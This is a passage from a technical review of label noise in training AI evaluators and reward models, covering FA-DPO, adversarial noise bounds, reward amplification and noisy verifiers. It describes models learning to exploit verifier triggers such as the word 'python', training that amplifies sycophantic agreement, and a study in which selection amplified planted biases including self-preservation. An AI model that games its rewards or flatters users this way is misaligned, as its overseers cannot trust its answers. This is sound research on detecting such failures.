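ProMix, which selects examples it judges to be clean, was ahead only on the worst labels. The linear classifier had the advantage of pretrained features (see section 6). The researchers tuned its settings by cross-validation on the noisy labels, so they used no clean labels at any stage.

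Zhu and colleagues also estimated the signal strength for the worst labels. They fitted one linear classifier to the official labels and another to the human ones, and compared their predicted probabilities. Although about 40% of the worst labels are wrong, they conjecture that the signal strength is zero on at most 4% of the photographs. The linear classifier's results fit this estimate, since its error rate rose from about 1.3% with individual workers' labels to 4.3% with the worst ones.

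So most of the human errors in CIFAR-N fall on photographs where the right class is still the most likely label, and ignoring the noise is a good strategy there. But the researchers knew this only because they had the official labels, and nobody has made the same estimate for judgements of AI answers. In Wen and colleagues' experiments (section 5), evaluators accepted most of the wrong answers to reading questions after the model was trained, so the share of cases where the right label is not the most likely one could be much larger for AI answers.

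### Which input-dependent errors are harmless?

With two classes, Menon and colleagues' condition from section 1 is enough. It requires both labels to flip at the same rate at each input, and this rate to be below one half. Zhu and colleagues show that the condition is also necessary if it has to work for every possible distribution of true labels. With more classes, the errors at each input have to spread evenly over the wrong classes, because any preference for one wrong class could change which class is most likely at an input where the true classes are nearly tied.

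Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, show how little unevenness it takes. They assume that the two error rates at any input add up to at most ρ, which is below 1. Their example has three inputs. One is certainly right, one is certainly wrong, and the third is ambiguous. If ρ is 0.4, there are again two worlds:

- The ambiguous answer is right 62.5% of the time, and the evaluator rejects 20% of the right answers of this kind.
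- The ambiguous answer is right 37.5% of the time, and the evaluator passes 20% of the wrong answers of this kind.

Either way, the evaluator marks the answer "right" exactly half of the time. The best prediction is "right" in one world and "wrong" in the other, and no number of marks can show which world we are in. Under class-conditional noise, the error rates at the two certain inputs would apply to the whole data set. Here they reveal nothing about the rates at the ambiguous input.

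Im and Grigas prove that no method can guarantee an excess risk below ρ/16, or 2.5 percentage points when ρ is 0.4. They also prove that plain training loses at most 3ρ compared with training on clean labels, apart from a term that shrinks with more data. Both bounds are proportional to ρ, so Im and Grigas conclude that plain training achieves the optimal rate. But the constants differ by a factor of 48, and the upper bound is uninformative once ρ reaches one third, because it is then at least 100%.

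Relative signal strength gives a more precise answer. Evaluator R also has ρ = 0.4, since both error rates are 20%, yet R's errors do no lasting harm. The harm depends on whether errors reverse the recorded majority, which the size of ρ does not show.

Even errors that leave the best classifier unchanged can cause problems if developers want more than the most likely label. Suppose they want to pass only answers with at least a 90% chance of being right. Menon and colleagues show that a threshold t on the true probability corresponds to a threshold of

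t + e(x)(1 − 2t)

on the recorded one. For t = 0.9, this is 90% where the evaluator never errs, 74% where the error rate is 20% and 58% where it is 40%. The developers would need the error rate at every input. Only for t = ½ does the rate drop out.

Ranking answers, as a reward model does, requires different conditions. Menon and colleagues prove that the recorded probabilities put answers in the right order if errors are most common where p(x) is near one half and become rarer as p(x) approaches zero or one. The two error rates may differ, but the rate of rejecting right answers minus the rate of passing wrong ones must not rise as answers become more likely to be right. These conditions fit evaluators who struggle with close calls, but not B, whose errors all fall on answers that are certainly wrong.

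When the conditions hold, a method can use them. Menon and colleagues tested the Isotron, an algorithm that learns a linear score and a never-decreasing curve that turns the score into a probability. In a harder version of section 1's test on handwritten sixes and sevens, with 44.6% of the labels flipped, the Isotron labelled 80.9% of clean test images correctly, compared with 68.7% for a least-squares classifier. On zeros and nines from another set, with 43.8% flipped, the gain was much smaller (64.7% against 61.9%).

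### Estimating an error rate for each input

Several methods go further and try to estimate a separate error rate for each input. The labels alone do not determine these rates, so each method needs a further assumption to estimate them.

Xiaobo Xia and colleagues (2020) assume that errors depend on the parts of an input, such as the ears or wheels in an image. Each part has its own transition matrix, and the matrix for a whole image is a weighted average of the matrices for its parts. Thousands of images share the same parts, so there are far fewer unknowns. The method learns the matrices from anchor points, the perfect examples of section 3. If polish were a part, a set of polished answers that were certainly wrong would reveal B's error. But, as in section 3, searching B's marks would not find these answers, because B always passes them.

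Antonin Berthon and colleagues (2021) assume that each label comes with a confidence score, the probability that the label is correct. These scores make it much easier to estimate the error rates, but they are hard to obtain. B would presumably report high confidence in the polished wrong answers. An accurate score for those answers would be zero, and assigning it would already correct B's marks.

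Jiacheng Cheng and colleagues (2020) assume known upper limits on the error rates. If a developer knows that the evaluator marks every kind of wrong answer "right" at most 30% of the time, then any answer marked "right" more than 65% of the time is more likely right than wrong, by the threshold formula from section 3. The method trains on the examples whose correct label it can infer this way, and asks human experts to label some of the others. For biased B, the true upper limit is 100%, which raises the threshold to 100%, so no answer can exceed it. A developer who wrongly assumed a limit of 30% would conclude that all of the polished wrong answers were right.

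A developer could also assume that polish has no bearing on whether an answer is right. This rules out the possibility that B is perfect, because the right answer would then depend on polish. The plain answers then show that agreement with the textbook is what counts, so the 200 polished answers that contradict it must be errors. But this conclusion depends on the assumption. A developer who wrongly assumed that the textbook had no bearing on polished answers would conclude that B was perfect, and nothing in the marks would contradict this.

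Yang Liu, Hao Cheng and Kun Zhang prove in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (2023) that, without extra assumptions, identifying the transition matrix at an individual input requires more than one recorded label for that input. The additional labels must also meet certain conditions, most importantly independence (see section 9).

### FA-DPO

The same difficulty appears in preference training. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Flipping-Aware Direct Preference Optimization (FA-DPO), a method that estimates a flip probability for each pair of answers. It assumes that the evaluator first chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and that something then flips the recorded choice with a probability that depends on the pair.

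Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, and let ε once more be a flip probability, now for this particular pair. The loss is

−log((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)).

With one ε for all pairs, this would be the forward-corrected loss from section 3. Under ordinary DPO, the strength of the push towards the recorded choice is proportional to 1 − p. FA-DPO multiplies this by

(1 − 2ε)p / ((1 − 2ε)p + ε).

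The table shows the resulting push for three values of p. A negative push moves the model away from the recorded choice. The figures for cDPO and rDPO use a flip rate of 20%.

| Method | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| cDPO | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| rDPO | 1.23 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| FA-DPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| FA-DPO, ε = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FA-DPO, ε = 0.8 | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.21 |

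DPO and rDPO push the model hardest towards labels it finds very unlikely, which encourages it to memorise them. FA-DPO pushes much less on these labels. At a flip probability of 50% the pair has no effect, and above that the model learns the opposite of the recorded choice. In principle, FA-DPO can therefore succeed where most labels of some kind are wrong.

Xu and colleagues prove that the method is consistent if the flip probabilities are correct and none of them is exactly one half, meaning that the rule with the lowest FA-DPO loss on flipped labels also has the lowest DPO loss on clean labels. The proof applies Patrini and colleagues' theorem on forward correction to each pair. Under a second theorem, gradient descent finds the right parameters for the flip probabilities if the preference model is already correct.

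Each theorem assumes what the other is supposed to establish, so together they do not show that FA-DPO can learn both the true preferences and the flip rates from flipped labels. In section 3's example, an answer with a 2-point lead wins 73% of comparisons when 20% of the labels are flipped. It would also win 73% with a 1-point lead and no flips, or if the other answer led by 2 points and 80% of the labels were flipped.

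More generally, replacing every p by 1 − p and every ε by 1 − ε leaves the FA-DPO loss unchanged. Any solution that fits the labels therefore has a mirror image that fits them equally well, with every preference reversed and the opposite flip rate. The training procedure determines which of the two the model learns. Xu and colleagues use a warm-up that trains the flip model first, relying on the same early learning as sample selection. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 96.8–98.6% with this warm-up and 77.0–85.0% without it.

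### What FA-DPO can learn about length

FA-DPO restricts what the flip probability can depend on so that it can't explain everything. The probability is a logistic function of the two answers' lengths, their perplexities (how improbable the text is under the language model), and the rewards the model gives them. For each of these features, the method uses only the average of the two answers' values and the absolute difference between them.

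Swapping the two answers changes neither the average nor the absolute difference. Xu and colleagues chose this symmetry because the order in a corrupted pair can be arbitrary. As a result, the flip probability is the same whichever answer won. It can rise when both answers are long or when one is much longer than the other, but it cannot depend on whether the longer answer won.

This is enough to learn that a kind of pair is hard to judge, but not that evaluators favour the longer answer. Suppose one answer in each pair has 100 words and the other has 300. When the longer answer is better, evaluators always choose it. When the shorter answer is better, they still choose the longer one 60% of the time, so they choose the better answer in only 40% of these pairs.

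A single flip probability cannot correct this. The method keeps the recorded majority preference in both kinds of pair if the probability is below one half, and reverses both if it is above. A correct ranking requires reversing only the pairs where the shorter answer is better. Unless perplexity or reward separates the two kinds of pair, FA-DPO fits the labels perfectly with no flips and always ranks the longer answer higher.

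Using the signed difference in length instead would let the flip probability depend on which answer won. But the labels could then mean either that evaluators wrongly favour length or that longer answers are better, and the method would again need outside information to tell which.

Xu and colleagues assume two stages, in which the evaluator's own judgement is the intended label and outside causes, such as distraction or someone altering the records, may then flip it. By this definition, an evaluator who sincerely but wrongly prefers the longer answer has not made an error.

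### How Xu and colleagues made the errors

The researchers flipped labels in two public data sets, UltraFeedback and HH_Golden. HH_Golden is a version of Anthropic's preference data with a wide gap in quality between the preferred and rejected answers. They first removed pairs with nearly equal scores from UltraFeedback. They then used a randomly initialised logistic model to compute a flip probability from the kinds of features listed above, and reversed every label whose probability exceeded 0.8. They controlled the share of reversed labels by adjusting the model.

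Every chosen pair therefore had an error, and the rest had none. The table shows the percentage of clean test pairs that Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, ranked correctly after training.

| Method | UltraFeedback, none flipped | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped | HH_Golden, none flipped | HH_Golden, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 51.9 | 98.9 | 58.6 |
| ROPO | 70.8 | 54.1 | 98.8 | 62.0 |
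| cDPO | 67.2 | 53.9 | 99.2 | 60.9 |
| rDPO | 70.1 | 47.7 | 96.8 | 56.8 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 70.8 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

With 40% of the labels flipped, every method that does not estimate separate flip probabilities fell close to chance on UltraFeedback, while FA-DPO lost about two points of accuracy. FA-DPO also kept its accuracy with larger models. On UltraFeedback with the same share of labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B reached 78.9% with FA-DPO and 66.6% with ROPO, the best of the other methods.

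FA-DPO succeeded on errors that reach a local rate of 100%, but the conditions suited the method. The features that determined the flips did not depend on the order of the pair, and neither do FA-DPO's features. The tests created some mismatch by limiting FA-DPO to the length features, but length was also among the features that determined the flips.

The unflipped pairs probably helped as well. The same qualities make an answer good in flipped and unflipped pairs, so the 60% of pairs with correct labels could teach the model to recognise good answers. The flipped labels then contradicted what the model had learned, and the length of a pair could partly predict where this happened. An evaluator who favours long answers would not produce this pattern, because the wrong labels would all support the simple rule that longer answers are better.

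The tests without added flips are the closest to real annotation errors, and their results are weaker. On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO's accuracy in ranking pairs was 2.3 points higher than the next best method's. But when another language model compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training, FA-DPO won 66.9% of the comparisons and plain DPO won 67.0%. The original UltraFeedback labels also came from a language model, so these tests do not show whether FA-DPO can find the errors that people make.

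## What happens when errors are chosen by an adversary or sought out by the model being trained?

Xu and colleagues used a random formula to choose which labels to flip in their tests. Learning theorists also study errors that an adversary places where they do the most damage. Training a language model on an evaluator's approval can have a similar effect without any adversary, because the model writes more of the answers that the evaluator wrongly approves.

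### An adversary who must stay below one half

Massart noise is input-dependent noise whose local error rate never exceeds a limit m below one half, a condition from section 1. The learner does not know the local rates. Equivalently, each label is right with probability 1 − m, and an adversary picks the label the rest of the time.

As section 1 showed, a learner with enough labels can still find the best rule. The difficulty is the amount of computation. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, studied linear rules and began with a loss that works under symmetric noise. For each label that a rule contradicts, the loss adds 1 − λ times the input's distance from the rule's boundary. For each label that the rule matches, it subtracts λ times the distance. The average loss at an input is therefore

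(share of labels that the rule contradicts − λ) × distance.

If λ is 20% and every label has a 20% chance of being wrong, a correct prediction contradicts 20% of the labels and has an average loss of zero, while a wrong prediction contradicts 80% and has an average loss of 0.6 times the distance. Minimising the loss therefore favours the true rule.

Under Massart noise with a limit of 20%, some inputs may have no errors. A correct prediction on one of these clean inputs contributes −0.2 times its distance from the boundary, so a rule can lower its loss by keeping clean inputs far from its boundary. A clean input two units from the boundary on the correct side contributes −0.4, which cancels the 0.4 from a clean input half a unit away on the wrong side. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that for every convex loss, there is data with this kind of noise on which the linear rule that minimises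 the loss does no better than guessing.

Their algorithm uses the same loss repeatedly:

1. Find a linear rule that nearly minimises the loss.
2. Find a distance beyond which this rule contradicts at most about a share m of the labels, and keep its predictions there.
3. Set those inputs aside and return to step 1 with the rest.

Step 2 is always possible because the true rule never has a positive average loss. The minimum average loss is therefore zero or less, so the rule that reaches it must have some region far from its boundary where it contradicts few labels.

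The final classifier contradicts at most a share m of the recorded labels, plus an amount the developer can make as small as desired. This was the first efficient algorithm with a useful guarantee. Until then, nobody knew an efficient way to guarantee an error rate of even 49% when m was 1%.

The guarantee can still be far from the best possible result. In section 2's milder version of evaluator B, the evaluator passes 45% of the polished wrong answers and makes no other errors. The average error rate is 9%, so the true rule contradicts 9% of the marks, but m is 45%. With only four kinds of answer, a developer could find the true rule by counting the marks. In a problem with thousands of features, the algorithm guarantees only that its classifier contradicts no more than about 45% of the marks. Diakonikolas and colleagues give a bound of 2m on the classifier's error against the intended labels,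 which is no better than guessing once m reaches 25%.

The gap is probably unavoidable. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error rate below some constant times m, even when the best linear rule makes almost no errors. The proof assumes that a problem called Learning with Errors is as hard as cryptographers believe.

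### An adversary who can put errors anywhere

Under Valiant's malicious noise (see section 1), an adversary replaces a share c of the examples, inputs included. The adversary knows the true rule and the learner's current state, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, prove a limit that holds for every learner, however much data and computing time it has. If the learner must mislabel fewer than a share ε of the right answers and fewer than a share ε of the wrong ones, then c has to be below

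ε / (1 + ε).

For an error rate of 10%, the limit is 9.1%.

The proof sets up two worlds, as section 7 did for evaluator B. In each world, 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones belong to the two disputed kinds in the table. The adversary replaces one example in eleven but keeps its label. It replaces examples labelled "right" with the disputed kind that is really wrong, and examples labelled "wrong" with the disputed kind that is really right. The last two columns show what the learner sees, which is the same in both worlds.

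| Kind of answer | World 1 | World 2 | Share of examples labelled "right" | Share of examples labelled "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed, right | Right | Right | 81.8% | 0% |
| First disputed kind | Right | Wrong | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Second disputed kind | Wrong | Right | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Undisputed, wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0% | 81.8% |

However the learner labels a disputed kind of answer, it mislabels 10% of the right answers or 10% of the wrong ones in one of the two worlds.

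The table also shows why the limit lies there. If the learner draws equally many examples with each label, half of the labels on each disputed kind are wrong. The false labels on those kinds would be a minority if c were smaller and a majority if c were larger. A Massart adversary can control 45% of the labels at every input without hiding the true rule from a learner with unlimited computing time. A malicious adversary can hide it with only 9.1% of the examples, because it can concentrate them on rare inputs until half of the labels there are wrong.

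Learners can tolerate some malicious noise. Kearns and Li show that, for a finite set of candidate rules and enough data, a rule that disagrees with nearly the fewest examples meets the target error rate ε whenever c is below ε/4. For a target of 10%, this holds when c is below 2.5%. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes the noise rate as essentially a floor on the achievable error under several adversarial models. Random noise at a rate below one half sets no such floor, as section 1 explained.

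No adversary chose evaluator B's errors, but they have the same shape, because they all fall on the polished wrong answers.

### How training on approval shifts the answers

So far, the answers that the evaluator sees have stayed the same. When developers train a model on an evaluator's approval, the mix of answers changes. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised version of this training, in which the model maximises its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by

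exp(βr) / Z,

where r is the answer's reward, β sets how strongly training pushes towards high rewards, and Z is the average of exp(βr) over the original model's answers.

Let g be any feature of an answer, such as 1 if it agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it does not. After training, the average of g is the original average of g × exp(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the original average of g gives

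change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance over the original model's answers. A feature therefore becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur in answers with a large exp(βr), whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes

p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / Z,

where p is the original share of answers with the feature, and M₁ and M₀ are the averages of exp(βr) over the answers with and without it. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the model almost always or almost never gives such answers. A model that reliably corrects a false belief will therefore go on correcting it, even if the reward favours agreement.

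Suppose evaluator B gives a reward of 1 for a "right" mark and 0 for a "wrong" one, and the model answers every question with the mix of answers from section 1. With β = 2, the formula gives M₁ = 7.39 for polish, M₀ = 4.19 and Z = 5.79. The share of polished answers rises by 0.25 × 3.19 / 5.79, or 13.8 percentage points.

| Share of answers, in percent | Before training | β = 2 | β without limit |
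|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, right | 25.0 | 31.9 | 33.3 |
| Plain, wrong | 25.0 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Polished, right | 30.0 | 38.3 | 40.0 |
| Polished, wrong | 20.0 | 25.5 | 26.7 |
| B's error rate | 20.0 | 25.5 | 26.7 |
| Wrong answers that B passes | 44.4 | 85.5 | 100 |

B judges exactly as before, but B's error rate is no longer 20%. Loss correction requires the share of wrong answers that B passes, and that share nearly doubles at β = 2. A developer who used the old figure of 44.4% would correct for the wrong rate.

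In this example, the model's accuracy improves from 55% to 70% because B still rejects unpolished wrong answers. The result is worse on hard questions. Suppose the model is right only 10% of the time and polishes half of its answers regardless of content. B's error rate is then 45% before training and approaches 82% as β grows. B's approval rate approaches 100%, but the model's accuracy approaches only 18%.

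Whether training makes a feature more or less common can depend on how strong the training is. Weak training makes a feature more common only if answers with it have a higher average reward than answers without it. Suppose that every answer correcting a false belief has a reward of 1, while 95% of the answers agreeing with the belief have a reward of 0 and the other 5% have a reward of 5. The agreeing answers have an average reward of only 0.25, so they become rarer at β = 0.1. At β = 1, they become more common because the few with a reward of 5 have a much larger effect.

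Developers can also use a reward model without any further training. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Selection multiplies an answer's probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the model's answers whose reward is no higher than that answer's. With N = 16, an answer at the 95th percentile becomes 7.4 times as likely, while an answer at the median almost disappears. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average of g changes by N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), so best-of-N selection also amplifies features that are common among the highest-reward answers.

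### When do preference labels reward agreement?

Evaluators sometimes favour answers that agree with the user (see section 5), but this does not always teach a reward model to favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues measure the bias using only mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing answer and one correction, because comparisons within either group don't show which group should get the higher reward. Their bias statistic is the average, over mixed pairs, of the log-odds that evaluators prefer the agreeing answer. If the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than corrections exactly when this statistic is positive.

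The average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose each pair contains an agreeing answer and a correction. Evaluators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is excellent. Agreeing answers win 54% of all comparisons. But the log-odds are 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth, so the average is −0.09 and corrections get the higher average reward.

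If real preferences do not fit the formula, the statistic has to exceed a margin before it guarantees a reward for agreement. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model is off by two percentage points on average, the margin is 0.02/(0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.22. This is the log-odds of a 55.5% preference, so the guarantee would not cover a slight bias.

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with the user. They took questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For every question, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsing answers had the higher average reward. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it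 was sure.

They also used best-of-N selection on a model that had not yet trained on preferences. As N grew, the share of endorsing answers rose on questions where the reward favoured endorsement and fell on the others. They had measured the rewards on answers from a different model, so the result was not simply a restatement of that measurement.

These experiments support the link between a reward gap and a change in behaviour. They do not test whether biased labels produced the gap, because the researchers scored answers with already trained reward models without examining the preference data behind them. The theory also assumes unlimited preference data and exact optimisation. On most questions, the reward models favoured the correction, so optimisation reduced agreement.

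### A penalty for agreement

To stop training from making agreement more common, Shapira and colleagues subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Among all models that agree no more often than the original one, the smallest departure from ordinary training subtracts

max{0, (1/β) log(M₁ / M₀)}.

They prove that this solution is unique when departure is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

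The same calculation works for evaluator B's polished answers. With β = 2, the penalty is ½ × log(7.39/4.19), or 0.28. Training then leaves the share of polished answers at 50% and polished wrong answers at 20%. Accuracy reaches 74%, compared with 70% without the penalty. The penalty prevents training from amplifying the initial error but does not remove it.

To apply the penalty, a developer needs to know which prompts contain a false belief and needs a program that detects whether an answer endorses it. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement is often implicit, and that a model trained against an imperfect detector may exploit the detector's mistakes. They did not test the penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

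### Alignment tampering

A bias can also grow when every preference label is right. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed this in *Alignment Tampering* with a model they had trained to combine a bias with good answers. When a prompt contained "can you", the model was supposed to give either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not, with equal probability.

The researchers then followed the usual steps of preference training. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1, standing in for a human evaluator, ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers to each prompt formed a pair. In 41.2% of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. This happened even though GPT-4.1 preferred the answer without "AI" 79.4% of the time when two answers were otherwise similar. Human evaluators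 who ranked the same kind of answers produced a similar imbalance (36.1% against 1.3%).

A reward model trained on these pairs scored the answer that mentioned "AI" higher in 76.9% of otherwise similar pairs. The share of answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19.4% to 100% after training with either PPO or DPO. Under best-of-N selection, the share rose from 20% to 60% as N went from 1 to 16. Selection also amplified nine other biases, including sexism, the promotion of brands such as Nike, and a tendency towards self-preservation.

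The preferred answers really were better, so these labels contain almost no errors for noise-robust training to drop or correct. Four existing reward models with no preference for the word "AI" also selected more answers containing it as N grew, because those answers were better.

Best-of-N selection did not increase the bias when answers with and without "AI" were about equally good. When those with "AI" were only slightly better, selection raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. The bias also grew in a model without a trigger phrase, from 45.4% to 97.2%.

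Two further experiments tested the biased preference data apart from the model that produced it. Hahm and colleagues first used the data to train two ordinary models that had no such link. The share of answers with "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other, far less than in the deliberately prepared model. They then mixed biased pairs into ordinary preference data. With just 5% biased pairs, best-of-N selection amplified the bias about as much as it did with the original biased data.

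Existing remedies reduced the bias but also limited gains in quality. Under PPO, two reward-modelling methods meant to resist irrelevant features, InfoRM and RRM, held the share of biased answers to at most 59% and 67% respectively, but the trained models beat the starting model in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With a third method, WARM, the bias reached 100% and the trained model won more than 90% of comparisons. Repeated rounds of preference training suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but quality improved more slowly. The researchers' own detector, which looks for answers that form two separate clusters with different rewards, had a false-positive rate of 56%.

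Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training ever links a harmful bias to quality this strongly. Their model needed specially made training data to form the link, so the experiments show what preference training does when the link exists, but not how often it arises.

### Correcting the errors of automatic verifiers

Developers who train models on mathematics or programming often replace human evaluators with a verifier, a program that checks each answer. Verifiers also make mistakes. A verifier that compares text may reject 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3, and a language model used as a verifier may accept a wrong answer because of its opening words.

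Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapt loss correction to this setting in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. As in section 3, they assume class-conditional errors, so the verifier passes wrong answers at a fixed rate e₀ and rejects right ones at a fixed rate e₁. Their backward correction replaces a reward R of 0 or 1 with (R − e₀)/(1 − e₀ − e₁), which equals the true reward on average.

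Their forward correction needs only e₁, the share of right answers that are rejected. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of each answer the model tries in proportion to a weight. The forward correction uses a weight of e₁ for an accepted answer and e₁ − 1 for a rejected one. Suppose e₁ is 20% and e₀, the share of wrong answers that are accepted, is 10%. The weights are then 0.2 and −0.8. A right answer has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong answer has an average weight of 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. On average, training therefore lowers the probability of wrong answers without directly changing that of right answers, so right answers become more common.

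The backward correction has no effect if a developer applies it before GRPO, the usual training method, normalizes the rewards. GRPO compares several answers to the same question, subtracting their average reward and dividing by the spread. This cancels any fixed rescaling of the rewards, including the backward correction. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after this step.

They first flipped rewards at random, with e₀ at 10% and e₁ at 20%. On the Qwen and Llama models, both corrections brought results close to those of training on clean rewards. They then used a real rule-based verifier and estimated e₁ during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the forward correction improved average accuracy over uncorrected training by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on which of four models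 they trained.

A further test let the errors depend on the answer's format. The verifier rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, and passed 20% of wrong answers. Uncorrected training reduced average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. This test is harder than one with fixed error rates, but the error rates in every format stayed below one half, and no kind of wrong answer was more likely to pass than another. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can depend on content, for example when certain phrases make a judge more lenient.

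Evaluator B never rejects a right answer, so e₁ is 0, and the forward correction gives every accepted answer a weight of 0 and every rejected answer a weight of −1. Polished wrong answers, which B accepts, get the same weight as right ones, and their share grows as training makes plain wrong answers rarer.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Random errors mostly slow learning down. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions reached 72.0% accuracy on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% when trained without errors. But tolerance varies, and a different model collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30%.

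False positives do far more damage if the model can learn to produce whatever triggers them. Egashira and colleagues made a verifier accept any answer containing the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate verifier. When the trigger was the opening "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage tracked the trigger's reward advantage multiplied by how often the model initially used it. Shapira and colleagues' formula similarly multiplies a reward gap by p(1 − p).

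The errors need not be independent to be harmless, because errors that occur together on one question do not train the model to write a particular kind of answer on the next. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on eight answers to the same question, although difficult questions may explain part of it. At that correlation, the eight errors carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Yet Plesner and colleagues found that reversing all the rewards for up to 15% of the questions lowered the best validation reward by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

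Error rates also change during training, as they did for evaluator B. In results that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. That comparison did not involve reinforcement learning, and Gupta and Joshi treat such a shift as a hypothesis for verifiers with reference answers. By contrast, leaky unit tests accepted some wrong programs, but the share of these did not grow over 800 training steps.

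Gupta and Joshi found that corrections like those of Cai and colleagues work when error rates depend only on whether an answer is right. When the wrong reference answers came from the model's own typical mistakes, forward correction failed even when it used the true error rates. Nobody has tested either correction on false positives that a model can learn to trigger. Their review covers automatic verifiers, not people. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the results may not carry over to other models.

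## Does agreement among several evaluators reveal a shared bias?

One evaluator's marks cannot show where that evaluator is wrong (see section 7), so developers often ask several evaluators to mark each answer and take agreement as a sign of accuracy. Comparing the marks can reveal mistakes that evaluators make separately, but a mistake that most of them share looks correct.

### Estimating error rates without the right answers

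The standard method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often doctors err when they record patients' histories, although nobody knew the true histories. Their model gives each evaluator a separate transition matrix. The algorithm alternates between guessing the labels and estimating the matrices:

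1. Guess the true label of every answer, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and count how common each class is and how often each evaluator gave each label to each class.
3. For each answer, use these figures to calculate the probability of each true label given the evaluators' marks.
4. Return to step 2 with the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the figures stop changing.

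In step 3, the probability of a class is proportional to how common the class is, multiplied by the probability that each evaluator would give the recorded mark to an item of that class. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which 20% of items belong to class 1 and 80% to class 2. Two annotators label an item 1 and a third labels it 2. The first two give label 1 to 40% and 30% of class 2 items, while the third gives label 2 to only 10% of class 1 items. Class 1 gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 and class 2 a weight of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. The item therefore has only an 11% probability of belonging to class 1, although two of the three annotators labeled it 1.

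Multiplying the probabilities assumes that evaluators err independently given the true label. For example, if one evaluator passes a wrong answer, another must be no more likely to pass it than to pass other wrong answers. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) notes that, for human coders, this assumption essentially requires errors to come from pure mistakes or inattention, not from biases related to the content.

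If the assumption holds, three evaluators are enough for two classes. The seven unknowns are the share of right answers and two error rates for each evaluator. The evaluators' marks on an answer can form eight combinations, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. Two evaluators give only three such numbers for five unknowns. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023), which models an input's labels as draws from a mixture, puts the requirement at 2C − 1 labels per input for C classes, or 19 for ten classes.

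As with FA-DPO in section 7, a solution with every label reversed fits the data equally well, so developers also have to assume that evaluators are mostly right. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the model cannot separate truth from lies if too many annotators always give the wrong answer.

### Panels of three

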